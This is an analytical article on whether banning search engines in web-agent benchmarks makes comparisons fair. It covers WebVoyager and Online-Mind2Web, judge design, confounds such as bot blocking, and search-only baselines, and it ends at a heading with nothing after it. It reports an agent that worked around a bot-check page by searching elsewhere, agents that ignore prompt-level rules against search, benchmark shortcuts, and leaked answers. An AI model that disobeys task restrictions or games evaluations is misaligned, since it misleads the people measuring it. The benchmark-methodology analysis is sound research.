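# Search engines in web-agent benchmarks: whether banning them makes comparisons fair, and what allowing them changes

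## What web-agent benchmarks test and what they say about search

A web agent is an AI system that does tasks by operating a web browser. The user asks in ordinary language for something such as a cheap flight or a recipe, and the agent loads pages, clicks links, fills in forms and scrolls until it has an answer or reaches its step limit. Developers compare web agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way to judge whether the agent completed each one. Some benchmarks use copies of websites that the researchers host themselves, while live benchmarks use the real sites.

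On the real web, an agent can leave the site that the task's author had in mind and use a general search engine such as Google to quickly find another site where the task may be easier. Some benchmark developers have responded with a search restriction, a rule against using a general search engine during a run. The agent may still use a site's own search box, since typing "lasagna" into the search box on a recipe site is part of using the site. Other developers give the agent a command that opens Google.

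### From task to success rate

Each run starts with a task and a start URL, the web address open in the browser when the agent takes over. The named site is the website where the agent is meant to do the task.

What follows is a loop. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, built an agent and a benchmark that share the name, and they write the loop out formally. At step $t$ the model receives a context

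$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t, I)$$

where $I$ is the instruction, each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ is an earlier action. An observation is a screenshot with numbered labels on the things the agent can click, plus some text from the page. The model picks the next action, $a_t = M(c_t)$, the browser performs it, and the environment returns a new observation, $o_{t+1} = E(o_t, a_t)$. In practice the authors pass along only the three latest observations, because a long history of old pages can confuse the model. The loop ends when the agent gives an answer or reaches the limit of 15 steps. The record of its actions and of the pages it saw is the trajectory.

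To decide whether the agent succeeded, He et al. relied mainly on people, who looked at every screenshot and action and gave a yes-or-no verdict. Three annotators judged each trajectory on a subset of 300 tasks, and their agreement before any discussion was a kappa of 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because human judging is slow, He et al. also tried using a language model, GPT-4V, to judge the trajectories. It matched the human verdict 85.3% of the time when given all the screenshots and 75.3% when given only the last one.

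The success rate is the share of tasks that the judge marks as complete. The WebVoyager agent's rate in 2024 was 59.1% by human judgement. The success rate does not measure whether the agent took a sensible route, so a run that gets its answer from the first Google result counts the same as one that works through a site's menus and filters.

### WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web

The WebVoyager benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 websites, with 40 to 45 tasks each. The sites include Allrecipes, Amazon, Booking, GitHub, Google Flights, Wolfram Alpha and Google Search. The WebVoyager paper describes Google Search as a universal site from which an agent can reach any other. The researchers took their first tasks from an older dataset, Mind2Web, and had GPT-4 Turbo generate more in the same style. They checked by hand that the answers were available on the corresponding site, but did not require that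 they be available only there. About 22% of the tasks have a fixed reference answer. The others are open-ended, have too many right answers to list, or depend on information that changes, such as ticket prices.

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced the second benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites. They thought WebVoyager was too easy and too narrow, partly because a search engine alone could solve many of its tasks. When they checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web, 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions, so they kept 167, rewrote 24, took 34 from the related Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones. They dropped ambiguous tasks and tasks on sites with strong bot protection.

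Online-Mind2Web rates a task's difficulty by how many steps a human annotator needed. The 83 easy tasks took five or fewer, the 143 medium tasks took six to ten, and the 74 hard tasks took eleven or more.

In the original experiments, at least two people labelled each trajectory, and a third settled disagreements. Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge, WebJudge, which works in three stages. A language model first lists the key points in the task. It then scores every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps those that score 3 or more. Finally, it decides whether the agent succeeded, using the task, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions. It does not use the agent's final answer, because agents too often invent things there. When run on OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with the human labels 85.7% of the time.

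Under WebJudge's strict rules on filters, a run fails if the task asks for items under $50 and the agent sets the filter to under $25. It also fails if the agent types all the requirements into a search when it should have applied filters. But no criterion covers which website the agent used, and the judge isn't given the start URL. The instructions for WebVoyager's GPT-4V judge also don't cover which website the agent used. Either judge can therefore detect that an agent did the task on the wrong site only if the task's wording identifies the right one.

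The wording of a task often doesn't show which website the agent is supposed to use. Among the sample tasks that Xue and colleagues print, one is to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 "on CarMax". Another is to find boys' infant pajamas below $40, and only the start URL shows that the intended site is Macy's. Newer benchmarks also mix the two styles. *WebRetriever* (2026) lists a website beside each task, and its AOL example mentions AOL in the text, but its hiking-trail example doesn't mention Komoot, the intended site.

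### One recipe under four rules

One WebVoyager task shows how much the rules on search differ. The agent has to find a vegetarian lasagna recipe that uses zucchini and is rated at least four stars. The start URL is the recipe site Allrecipes, which the task text does not mention.

**The original WebVoyager rule** is the loosest. The start URL implies a site, but Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergence WebVoyager*, their audit of the benchmark, that nothing holds the agent to it. In the original paper, He and colleagues wanted an agent that could browse the open web, and they designed it to be able to leave the start site. One of its seven actions, "Jump to Search Engine", opens Google and is intended for an agent that is stuck on a site and needs to start afresh. In a footnote on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out, they say that they prompt the agent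 to look for the information in alternative sources.

*Agent Task Report* (2026) is a public log of an agent doing more or less this. It records a run of the lasagna task on 15 May 2026 by Pilo, which Mozilla's *Upgrading Pilo to Support Human-in-the-Loop Browser Automation* describes as an open-source engine for web agents. Pilo's scaffold, the software that gives the underlying model its tools and instructions, included a web search tool and an instruction to focus on the starting site first and search the web only for supplementary information.

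The agent planned to search Allrecipes for vegetarian lasagna, filter by rating and check for zucchini. But the site returned only a holding page titled "Just a moment...", like those shown by bot checks. The agent waited three seconds twice, then reloaded the address, but got the same page. It then ran a web search for "vegetarian lasagna zucchini allrecipes.com" and answered with a recipe from a food blog, Del's Cooking Twist, that had five stars from six reviews. The automatic judge checked that the recipe was vegetarian, contained zucchini and had a high enough rating, and marked the run a success.

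The judge was right according to the wording of the task. But the run doesn't show that Pilo can use Allrecipes, because the agent never got past the holding page.

**The rule in the Online-Mind2Web experiments** would have stopped this run at the search. Xue and colleagues started every run at the start URL and prompted the agents "not to use Google Search", in order to isolate skill at navigating websites. An agent that obeyed would have stayed on the holding page until it gave up, and the run would have counted as a failure. Their benchmark drops sites with strong bot protection, which should make this case rarer. The rule names only Google Search, so read literally it might not cover Pilo's built-in search tool, though using that tool would go against the rule's purpose.

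**The Online-Mind2Web leaderboard notes** require less. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the leaderboard, tells submitters to "start from the specified websites, not Google Search", so that agents do not drift to other sites where the task is easier or harder. This instruction covers only where a run begins, so Pilo's run, which began on Allrecipes, would have complied, but it still ended in the way the notes are meant to prevent. One developer could follow the notes fully and leave a search tool on, another could copy the experimental prompt from the paper, and both would report a score on Online-Mind2Web.

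**Emergence WebVoyager**, a revised version of the older benchmark, has the strictest rule about which site an agent must use. Akkil and colleagues rewrote the tasks so that each one identifies its site. The lasagna task now opens with "Using the website" and the address of Allrecipes, but is otherwise nearly unchanged. An agent that completes the task on any other site fails, so the blog recipe would not count. The rules for blocked pages also differ. A person may step in when a CAPTCHA appears on a site that the task needs, and the evaluator may repeat a run when an outside problem clearly caused the failure. Under these guidelines, the right response to Pilo's holding page would probably have been human help or a second attempt on Allrecipes.

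This version still has a search-engine category, which contains 45 of its 535 tasks. The other 490 are divided evenly among 14 sites. In one search-engine task, the agent must start from a search engine of its choice, find Adobe's earnings press release for the fourth quarter of 2023, and report the earnings-per-share target it gives for the following quarter.

Ranking these rules from loose to strict obscures the fact that they restrict different things. The experimental prompt from Xue and colleagues restricts the use of Google, but an agent could still follow a link from Allrecipes to another site or type in another address from memory. The rule from Akkil and colleagues restricts where the agent does the task. As published, it does not fail an agent that looks up the recipe on Google, clicks a result on Allrecipes and finishes there, although their criteria for individual tasks can require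 particular interactions.

### Three uses of search

People who argue about search in benchmarks often conflate three things an agent can do with a search engine. An agent could do all three in the lasagna task.

*Finding a page on the named site.* The agent searches for the recipe and opens an Allrecipes page from the results. It still has to read the page to check the rating and ingredients, but it has skipped the site's search box and filters, which may have been most of what the task was testing. Pilo's query included "Allrecipes", so the agent was apparently attempting this.

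*Doing the task on another site.* The agent finds a suitable recipe elsewhere and never uses Allrecipes. Pilo's run ended this way. An agent can easily move from the first use to the second, because a page of search results usually contains links of both sorts and the agent picks whichever looks promising or happens to load.

Either of these can be a search shortcut, meaning the use of a general search engine to skip some or all of the navigation a task was meant to test.

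*Finding the benchmark's own answers.* Benchmark authors often publish their tasks and reference answers, and other people post logs of their runs. The log of Pilo's lasagna run, for example, includes both the task and the expected answer. If a search engine indexed that page, a later agent could find it while working on the same task. Retrieving pages that reveal a test's questions or answers during the test is called search-time contamination. It would do little harm here, because the expected answer only restates the requirements with a slightly higher rating, but it could do more harm on a task with one fixed answer.

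The four rules treat these uses quite differently.

| Rule | Page on the named site | Task done on another site | Benchmark's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, original | Permitted; the agent has a Google command | Permitted | No rule |
| Online-Mind2Web, experiments | Prompt forbids Google | Prompt forbids Google as the way there | Prompt forbids Google as the way there |
| Online-Mind2Web, leaderboard notes | No rule once the run has started on the named site | No rule once the run has started there, though the notes aim to prevent it | No rule |
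| Emergence WebVoyager | No general rule against it | Failure | No specific rule; the agent must still complete the task on the named site |

None of these rules was written to guard against leaked answers (last column), but a ban on search engines still gives some protection. A rule about which site the agent must use gives less, since an agent could read a leaked answer first and then perform the expected steps on the right site.

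### Benchmarks where search is the point

The points above apply to benchmarks that test whether an agent can operate a particular website. Other benchmarks test whether an agent can find information, so restricting search would remove the ability being tested. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) has 130 tasks that require long searches across the open web. These tasks typically take more than 50 actions each, while WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web tasks average fewer than ten. The system submits a written answer with citations. An automatic judge uses a scoring tree, with about 50 points on average, to check whether the answer meets the task's requirements and whether the cited pages support its statements. How the system found the answer and its sources does not affect the score.

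Some recent benchmarks fall between the two types. *SGR-Bench* (2026) makes choosing the site part of the test: the agent has to work out which specialised data site holds the answer, then set that site's controls so that the answer appears. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) deliberately uses tasks whose information is available on several websites, to reduce the effect of changes on the live web. Under Emergence WebVoyager's rule, by contrast, an agent that used a second site with the same facts would fail.

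The choice can vary within a single paper. He et al. also ran their agent on 90 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions for general AI assistants that does not specify websites. For those tasks, they told the agent to start with Google Search.

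## What the restriction holds constant and what it leaves out

The argument for restricting search is that the same goal can be much harder on one website than on another, depending, as Xue and colleagues note, on how the site is built. The OSU NLP Group gives this as its reason for starting every run on the named site. If one agent looks for pajamas on Macy's and another finds a shop with a simpler price filter, the second agent has an easier task even though both received the same instruction.

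Exam designers have long faced this problem, because some exams let candidates choose which questions to answer. Wainer, Wang and Thissen (1991), in *How Well Can We Equate Test Forms That Are Constructed by Examinees?*, point out that such an exam is in practice several different tests. Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, add that fairness then requires equating the tests, which means adjusting scores for differences in difficulty. This is hard because it depends on how candidates would have done on questions they didn't answer.

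An agent that picks its own website is like an exam candidate who picks which question to answer. The search restriction is meant to remove that choice, so that nobody has to adjust scores for differences in difficulty between websites. Unlike most examiners, benchmark developers can also test the same agent on the same task twice, once confined to the named site and once free to leave it.

### What changes when an agent changes site

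The choice of site introduces several confounds. A confound is a difference between two runs, other than the ability being measured, that changes their scores.

Site design is the most obvious factor. In *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) built two versions of an online shop with the same products, prices, stock and checkout. The "agent-ready" version also provided its product data in machine-readable files, labelled its controls more explicitly and added supporting evidence and dates. Three models attempted five tasks ten times each on both versions, for a total of 300 runs. Annotators marked 49.3% of the runs on the ordinary shop as full successes, compared with 89.3% on the agent-ready one.

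The results for individual models show how this could reverse a ranking. Grok 4 Fast beat GPT-4.1 on both versions, by 64% to 32% on the ordinary shop and by 94% to 86% on the agent-ready one. But if GPT-4.1 had reached the agent-ready shop while Grok 4 Fast stayed on the ordinary one, GPT-4.1 would have led by 86% to 64%. Two live shops might well differ by less, since Elnaffar and Rashidi designed one version for agents, with clearer labels and some extra information.

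Keeping agents on one site removes this problem, but it doesn't make the site equally hard for every agent. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) has 231 goals for three websites and six versions of each site, with interfaces modelled on different eras of the web. The goals and underlying data stayed the same, and people succeeded 97.1% of the time on every version. When the model Qwen-3 VL 8B worked from screenshots with numbered marks, its success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% depending on the version. When it read the pages' HTML instead, the range was only 20.4% to 27.8%, and its best result came on the oldest design, where it had done worst from screenshots. For someone comparing underlying models, the way an agent reads a page is a confound to hold fixed, but for someone comparing complete agents, it is part of the agent's ability.

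*Bot blocking* is a confound that a search restriction can make worse. An agent that is allowed to search can get around a blocked site, as Pilo did when Allrecipes showed it a holding page, but one that must stay on the site fails the task however well it can navigate.

*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) reports that some sites blocked the researchers' own agents when they ran on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web without the web search tool. Cambridge Dictionary, one of the 15 WebVoyager sites, blocked 93% of 86 attempts, while no other WebVoyager site blocked more than 2.4%. It accounts for 43 of the 643 tasks, so a laboratory that it blocks completely cannot score above about 93% on the benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, whose developers had tried to leave out heavily protected sites, nine sites with a total of 20 tasks blocked at least half of the attempts. The researchers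 dropped all these tasks, along with some impossible or outdated ones from WebVoyager. They ran one agent on both the full and the reduced sets, and its score rose from 60.3% to 69.2% on WebVoyager but only from 25.7% to 26.1% on Online-Mind2Web.

Agents don't all meet the same blocks, so blocking might change their ranking as well as lower their scores. Pham-Dinh and colleagues saw more bot checks as they sent more requests from one address, so a laboratory that runs many tasks in parallel may do worse than one that spaces them out. Agents also differ in how they identify themselves to websites. *FP-Agent* (2026) describes a test in which researchers used bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, on their own site. The controls blocked the browsing agent Manus but let through two others, Atlas Agent and Browser Use. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots,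 and the researchers think Cloudflare probably caught it because it identifies itself. If that is right, an agent can lose points on a restricted benchmark for disclosing that it is a bot.

Agents differ in how readily they leave a site to search the web, even when they face the same question and the same site. In *AX is the New AEO*, Finder, Elovic and colleagues (2026) had four agents answer customers' questions about 1,056 businesses. On websites that agents can read easily, openclaw averaged 6.9 web searches per run and claude-code averaged 0.1. The researchers work for ora, a company that scores websites on how well they serve agents, and they used its scores to sort the businesses. Their agents fetched pages as text and did not operate a browser. Because the models and the search tools varied together, we can't tell from the study why the agents differed. But the difference is large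 enough that a benchmark that allows search engines would partly measure an agent's tendency to search.

An agent's habit of leaving a site for a search engine may be worth measuring. In *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, Wainer and Thissen (1994) ask what examiners can learn from examinees' choices. A single success rate can't answer that question for web agents because it combines the decision to leave with how well the agent did afterwards.

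The judge's criteria can work against an agent that leaves the assigned site. WebJudge is as strict about sorting as it is about filters, so an agent must use a sort function if a task asks for the "cheapest" or "latest" item. This is reasonable on a site where an annotator has already found such controls, but another shop may offer only fixed price bands or no sorting at all. An agent could find suitable pajamas there for $25 and still fail because it could not set a filter to "below $40". WebJudge does waive the filter when a page already shows every available item, so some of these runs would pass. It is unclear how often the problem arises, but it lowers scores, whereas moving to an easier site raises them.

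### A simple model of the score

Suppose that an agent does a share $d$ of its tasks on sites other than the named one. Let $n$ be its success rate on the named site and $e$ its success rate elsewhere. Its overall success rate is

$$S = (1-d)\,n + d\,e$$

Under a rule that keeps the agent on the named site, $d = 0$ and $S = n$. The search gain, which is the success rate with search allowed minus the rate with search forbidden, is then

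$$S - n = d\,(e - n)$$

An agent gains from search only if it leaves the named site and does better on another one. The model covers only tasks done on another site. If an agent uses a search engine to find a page on the named site, the benefit appears as a higher $n$ when search is allowed.

Suppose agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks on the named site and never leaves it. Agent B succeeds on only 50% there, but when search is allowed, it does half its tasks on other sites and succeeds on 80% of those. With search forbidden, A leads by 60% to 50%. With search allowed, A still scores 60%, but B scores $0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.80 = 0.65$ and leads by five points.

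Small changes to the assumptions move the result a long way:

| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Search forbidden, both agents stay | 60% | 50% |
| Search allowed, B does half its tasks elsewhere | 60% | 65% |
| The same, but A also does half its tasks elsewhere and succeeds on 80% of them | 70% | 65% |
| Search forbidden, but B ignores the rule on a fifth of its tasks | 60% | 56% |
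| Search allowed, B leaves only the half of the tasks it would have failed | 60% | 90% |

B overtakes A once B does more than a third of its tasks on other sites. But if A left as often as B and did equally well on those sites, A would be ahead again. B's lead in the unrestricted test therefore comes entirely from leaving more often. It may do so because it correctly recognizes when a site won't work for a task, or because of one line in the instructions its developers wrote.

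The last row of the table shows a weakness in the basic formula, which treats the tasks on which an agent leaves the named site as typical of all its tasks. In practice an agent is more likely to leave when it is stuck. Let $n_L$ be the success rate it would have had on those tasks if it had stayed. The search gain is then $d\,(e - n_L)$. If B leaves only on tasks that it would have failed by staying, $n_L$ is zero and the gain is $0.5 \times 0.80$, or 40 points.

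$n_L$ can't be measured from unrestricted runs, because they don't show how the agent would have done under the restriction. Comparing the runs that stayed on the site with those that left can also mislead. Finder and colleagues found that their agents relied on a business's own site more often when questions about that business were easy for every agent. Among questions about setting up a product, answers built from the business's own site were about businesses with an average accuracy of 28.0%, while answers that drew on other sources or never read the site were about businesses averaging 17.4%. A raw comparison would have attributed to the site a difference that came from how easy the businesses were. The researchers therefore compared answers only within the same business, agent and type of question.

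In that fairer comparison, answers built from the business's own site got 48.3% of the requested facts right, while the other answers got 34.3%. Correct facts are a different measure from completed tasks, but in the model's terms $e$ was lower than $n$, so leaving the site gave worse results. This is to be expected for questions about a company's own prices and features, since the company is the best source. For a lasagna recipe, another site may be just as good. A search restriction can therefore raise some agents' scores and lower others', depending on the tasks.

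### What makes a comparison fair

Both rankings of A and B are valid. A is better at using the site it starts on, and B completes more tasks when it can visit any site. A ranking is the wrong one to cite only if the benchmark's developers, or the people quoting its scores, have said they mean the other ability.

Measurement researchers call this construct validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) defines as whether an instrument captures what it claims to measure. On this view, a comparison is fair if differences in score come from differences in the ability the score is supposed to represent. An agent's willingness to leave a site is a confound if the benchmark tests skill on that site, but part of the skill if it tests getting things done on the open web.

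A similar problem arises in school testing. *Comparability of Individual Students' Scores on the "Same Test"* (2020), a chapter published by the National Academy of Education, describes one test given under two sets of conditions. In one, every student has strict timing and few accommodations, while in the other every student can use a wide range of them. Scores from the two conditions probably can't be compared, but the chapter argues that whether either condition produces comparable scores depends on the question being asked about the students. For web agents, this means that anyone can rank A and B with search forbidden or with search allowed, as long as they say which, but they can't attribute the difference between A's restricted score and B's unrestricted score to skill.

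Xue and colleagues sorted the failures of OpenAI's Operator, the best agent in their experiments, and found that 57.7% were filter and sorting errors and only 19.6% were navigation errors, in which the agent strayed from the intended sequence of pages. So for a strong agent, much of the score on this restricted test depended on setting a site's controls exactly as the task required. That ability is useful but narrower than getting around the web, and a user who wanted cheap pajamas might not care whether the agent used the filter.

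### The dispute over realism

The most natural objection to the restriction is that people use search engines all the time, and an assistant that couldn't use them would be a strange product. A benchmark that forbids search may reward developers for improving a way of working that few users want.

Xue and colleagues are open to this complaint because two of their aims conflict. They argue that an accurate assessment should approximate how real users use agents as closely as possible, and they criticise older benchmarks for falling short. But they forbid Google in their own experiments in order to isolate one skill. The two aims are compatible up to a point, since Online-Mind2Web still uses realistic tasks on real sites. However, because it artificially limits how the agent may proceed, its success rate no longer predicts how often an agent would satisfy a user who leaves it free to search.

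Forbidding search reduces realism more in some tasks than in others. One task in the benchmark asks for the economy baggage allowance on Qatar Airways. The airline's own site is plainly the right place to look, so the ban makes that task only slightly less realistic. Another asks for an estimate of the federal income tax on $158,500, starting on the financial site SmartAsset. A user who typed that request would probably accept the result from any reliable calculator, so forbidding search makes the task much less realistic.

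Akkil and colleagues reply that the unrestricted setting can be the unrealistic one. They say that in many organisations an agent may have no access to general search, and that company policy or user preferences often limit it to approved sites and tools. This is a good reason to want a restricted test, because a company that plans to run an agent inside a few approved systems needs to know $n$ and would be misled by a high score that depends on using other sites.

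However, Akkil and colleagues give no figures for how common such restrictions are, and their benchmark mostly uses public consumer sites such as Allrecipes and Booking, which aren't typical of a company's internal tools. The argument also supports confining the agent to certain sites more directly than it supports banning search. A company could let an agent look up a page through Google as long as it did the work on an approved site, and the rule in Emergence WebVoyager would generally permit that. That rule is too loose for a company that blocks general search altogether.

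### Agents built around search, and agents that ignore the rule

A related objection is that the restriction handicaps agents designed around search. The original WebVoyager agent had its Google command, for instance, and openclaw relies heavily on search. A benchmark that bans search tests such agents in a form their developers never meant anyone to use.

This objection to the restricted ranking is weak if the question is how well an agent operates a given site, because an agent that uses search to avoid operating the site should score badly. The objection is much stronger against using the restricted score as a general measure of quality. Someone choosing an assistant for everyday errands would also want to see the unrestricted score, and might reasonably give it more weight.

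Developers who remove search can also remove other tools with it. Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed several other tools from their scaffold along with web search, including one that extracts information from a page with a language model and one that finds text on a page. They did this for every agent they trained or evaluated in that scaffold, so their own comparisons are consistent. But their results are for a more limited scaffold than its users normally run, and an agent that relied on those tools would lose more from their removal than one that did not.

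If the restriction is only an instruction, differences in obedience become a new confound. An agent that follows the prompt has $d = 0$, while one that forgets or works around it keeps some of the benefit of leaving. In the example above, agent B gains six points by ignoring the rule on a fifth of its tasks, and it would overtake A if it ignored the rule on more than a third. The more obedient agent would then rank lower, even though most users want obedience.

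*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) identifies 24 tasks in AutoLab, a set of tasks for agents, in which an agent could earn the score through a shortcut. Several agents did those tasks properly anyway. The paper argues that this doesn't make the benchmark valid, because validity cannot depend on an agent "declining to exploit an available path", and the next agent may take the shortcut. By the same reasoning, a search restriction that is only a sentence in the prompt controls the choice of site only for agents that comply, and a developer has to check the trajectories to know which agents those are.

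### What the rule does not equalise

Two agents that fully obey the same search rule on the same site may still be tested under quite different conditions. Xue and colleagues used one search rule, but they limited three open-source agents to 25 steps and allowed Claude Computer Use 3.7 50 steps. The open-source agents ran through Playwright, a browser automation tool. The Claude agents used a local copy of Chrome, and Operator ran only in a remote browser provided by OpenAI.

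The step limits could have affected the ranking. On the tasks it completed, Operator took on average 2.6 times as many steps as a human annotator. At that rate, a task that took a person 11 steps would take Operator about 29, more than the open-source agents were allowed. Operator scored 61.3% by human judgement and Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 56.3%, while the three open-source agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. The limit probably explains only part of that gap, though nobody can say how much without a run at equal limits. Most of the weaker agents' successful runs took about as many steps as a person's, and on tasks they failed they often repeated the same action, so extra steps might not have helped them much.

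Websites can vary with the visitor's *location*. Akkil and colleagues note that the sports site ESPN shows or hides whole sports depending on where the visitor is, and that European visitors may have to deal with a cookie banner first. They could identify the location for only three of the eleven published WebVoyager results they compared, two from India and one from the United States. Banning search engines does not remove this difference, because two agents that start at the same address can still see different pages.

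CAPTCHAs remain a problem even when search engines are banned. In three of those eleven results, a CAPTCHA counted as a failure, and the audit could not establish how CAPTCHAs were scored in the other eight. A developer who repeats a run after a CAPTCHA will report a higher score than one who doesn't, even if both agents stayed on the named site.

Dates can make the same task harder in one evaluation than in another. More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates, which evaluators have to move once they pass. One group moved them forward by eight months, and Pham-Dinh and colleagues moved those in 64 travel tasks forward by three years. On a site where the agent must click through a calendar month by month, a date further in the future means more clicks and more chances to go wrong.

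An agent can skip the website altogether by answering from memory. Akkil and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the original WebVoyager tasks ask for things that a language model may already know or could find with a simple search, such as the men's 100-metre world record. Banning search engines doesn't stop an agent from answering these tasks from memory. An agent that only recited a fact should fail under WebJudge, which ignores the final answer, but WebVoyager's automatic judge considers that answer along with the screenshots.

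Guessed URLs are the closest substitute for a search engine. Many sites put the search terms and filters into the address of the results page, so an agent that learned the pattern from its training data can type the address and get a filtered list without opening a menu. It can reach a help page or a product page the same way. This skips the navigation that the task was meant to test, but the agent uses no search engine and never leaves the named site. Pham-Dinh and colleagues removed the search tool from their scaffold but kept the action for opening an address. If knowing a site's addresses counts as a legitimate skill because experienced users do the same, it is harder to explain why finding the same page through Google should be forbidden.

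These leftover differences matter more as scores rise. Careerflow, which carries out human evaluation for Online-Mind2Web, lists Hark's Handoff agent at 97.67% and Yutori's Navigator n1.5 at 97.3% on its page *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*. If those agents kept to the named sites, leaving those sites could add at most three percentage points to either score. The gap between the two scores is about one task in 300, so one blocked page or one lucky guess at a web address could reverse their order.

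## How many tasks a search engine solves by itself

Banning search matters most if a search engine can do a large share of a benchmark's tasks without real use of the site named in the task. Xue and colleagues built a search-only agent to measure that share. The agent can run a search and read a result but can't operate a website.

### An agent that only searches

The agent writes a query for Google, then opens one of the returned links and checks whether the page contains the answer. It doesn't set filters, fill in forms or click any further.

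The researchers drew a random sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, stratified by website, and graded the results by hand. The agent solved 51%. The full WebVoyager agent had scored 59.1%, and Akkil and colleagues list 44% for its text-only version. The tasks, dates and graders differed, so the comparison is loose, but an agent that couldn't press buttons on websites did about as well as one designed to browse.

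Some of those 51 successes are less surprising because Google Search is one of the 15 WebVoyager sites. A stratified sample of 100 tasks should contain six or seven that are meant to start there. But even if the agent solved seven such tasks, it also solved 44 of the other 93, or 47%.

The agent could also open links to any site. The 51% therefore includes both tasks where Google led straight to a page on the named site and tasks where it led somewhere else, and Xue and colleagues don't report the two separately.

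They ran the same agent on 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, where it solved only 22%. Its success fell steeply with the number of steps that a human annotator had needed:

| Difficulty | Steps a person needed | Tasks tried | Solved by search alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 or fewer | 33 | Nearly 50% |
| Medium | 6 to 10 | 34 | 18% |
| Hard | 11 or more | 33 | 3% |
| All | | 100 | 22% |

The 3% for hard tasks is a single success.

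### How precise these figures are

With 100 tasks, the luck of the draw matters. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the margin of error on a proportion. If an agent solves a share $\hat p$ of $n$ tasks, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For WebVoyager this gives roughly 41% to 61%, and for Online-Mind2Web roughly 15% to 31%. The gap of 29 points between the benchmarks has a margin of about 13 points either way, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The result for hard tasks is much less certain: one success in 33 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 15%.

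The three open-source agents scored 28.0% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, close to the top of the Online-Mind2Web range, so they may have done only slightly better than a single Google query.

The second sample also had the wrong mix of difficulties, because the researchers took about a third from each level. Weighting the three success rates by the number of easy, medium and hard tasks in the full benchmark gives

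$$\frac{83 \times 0.50 + 143 \times 0.18 + 74 \times 0.03}{300} \approx 0.23$$

The published rates are rounded, and "nearly 50%" is imprecise. If the agent solved six medium tasks and one hard one, a total of 22 implies that it solved 15 of the 33 easy tasks, or 45%, and the weighted result is just under 22%. Either way, the correction barely changes the result, because the sample had too many easy tasks but also too many hard ones, and the two errors nearly cancel out.

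These calculations cover only the choice of tasks. Google's results change over time, and a newer model might write better queries. An agent that could try a second and third link would probably solve more tasks, so both figures likely understate what search can do.

### Why filters, forms and long tasks are harder

The sample tasks in Xue and colleagues' paper suggest why the method works better on one benchmark than on the other. Some look easy for the agent, though Xue and colleagues don't say which ones it solved. One task is to find out what to do after losing an item on a Megabus coach, and another is to find out what identification a passenger needs on Amtrak. Each answer is probably on a help page that Google can find directly.

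Other tasks require filling in a form. To get the FedEx Ground rate for a three-pound package from one zip code to another, someone has to enter the weight and both zip codes. The price appears only after that, so there may be no page for Google to find.

Filters cause a similar problem. One task asks for dermatologists within 10 miles of a New York zip code who accept a particular Medicare plan. Google can find the right directory, Healthgrades, but the agent has to set the location, distance and insurance filters there to get the list.

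*SGR-Bench* has a name for this, state-gated retrieval, and a formal definition. Let $V(W, s)$ be what website $W$ shows when its controls are in state $s$, and let $E(a)$ be the evidence for answer $a$. The evidence isn't visible in the default state $s_0$, but it becomes visible as the agent moves through a series of other states:

$$E(a) \not\subseteq V(W, s_0), \qquad E(a) \subseteq \bigcup_{t=1}^{k} V(W, s_t)$$

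A search engine usually takes an agent somewhere close to $s_0$. A few combinations of filters have their own indexed pages, such as a retailer's page for open-box televisions, but a site can't have one for every combination of price, distance and insurer.

Reaching the right site is often the easier part of such tasks. SGR-Bench examined 156 failed runs by agents with search tools and found that the agents had often reached a relevant source and then set it up wrongly. The agent drifted from the scope of the question in 37.2% of the failures and applied criteria that didn't match in 27.6%. These percentages can't show how common such tasks are on the web, because SGR-Bench removed tasks that a model with search could reliably solve by near-direct lookup.

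*Long tasks* are hard because the agent often can't write the final query until it has seen an earlier result. In one Online-Mind2Web task, the agent has to find the homepage of a SoundCloud user who reposted the top song on the site's Top 50 Rock chart. It has to look up the top song, or guess it, before it can search for people who reposted it.

A few tasks have no answer to look up. For instance, the agent has to make a meme with a frog in the background or solve a chess puzzle on the site.

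Grading can add to the difficulty too, since a grader who followed WebJudge's rules on filters would reject a suitable page found through Google.

In *DeepShop*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a very similar search-only agent on shopping tasks with many detailed requirements. They took 50 shopping queries from WebVoyager and Mind2Web-Live, then used GPT-4o to write variants and add product attributes, filters and sorting preferences over several rounds. The final 150 queries had on average 1.95 more filters than the originals. The agent, also run on GPT-4o, submitted the query to Google, opened the top page and answered from screenshots.

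The agent succeeded on 7.33% of the queries, or 11 of 150. It satisfied the filter requirements in 5.97% of the queries that had any, and the sorting requirements in 4.55%. This fits the explanation above, but the additions also made the queries long, with an average of 62 tokens (word fragments) compared with 29.5 for WebVoyager. Pasting so much text into Google is a poor way to search, and a shorter query might have found better pages, so not all of the failures show that the tasks required a site's controls. The results for product attributes suggest the same thing, because the agent got those right in only 7.33% of cases, even though a brand or colour is often visible on an ordinary product page.

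### Why one audit found 15% and another test 51%

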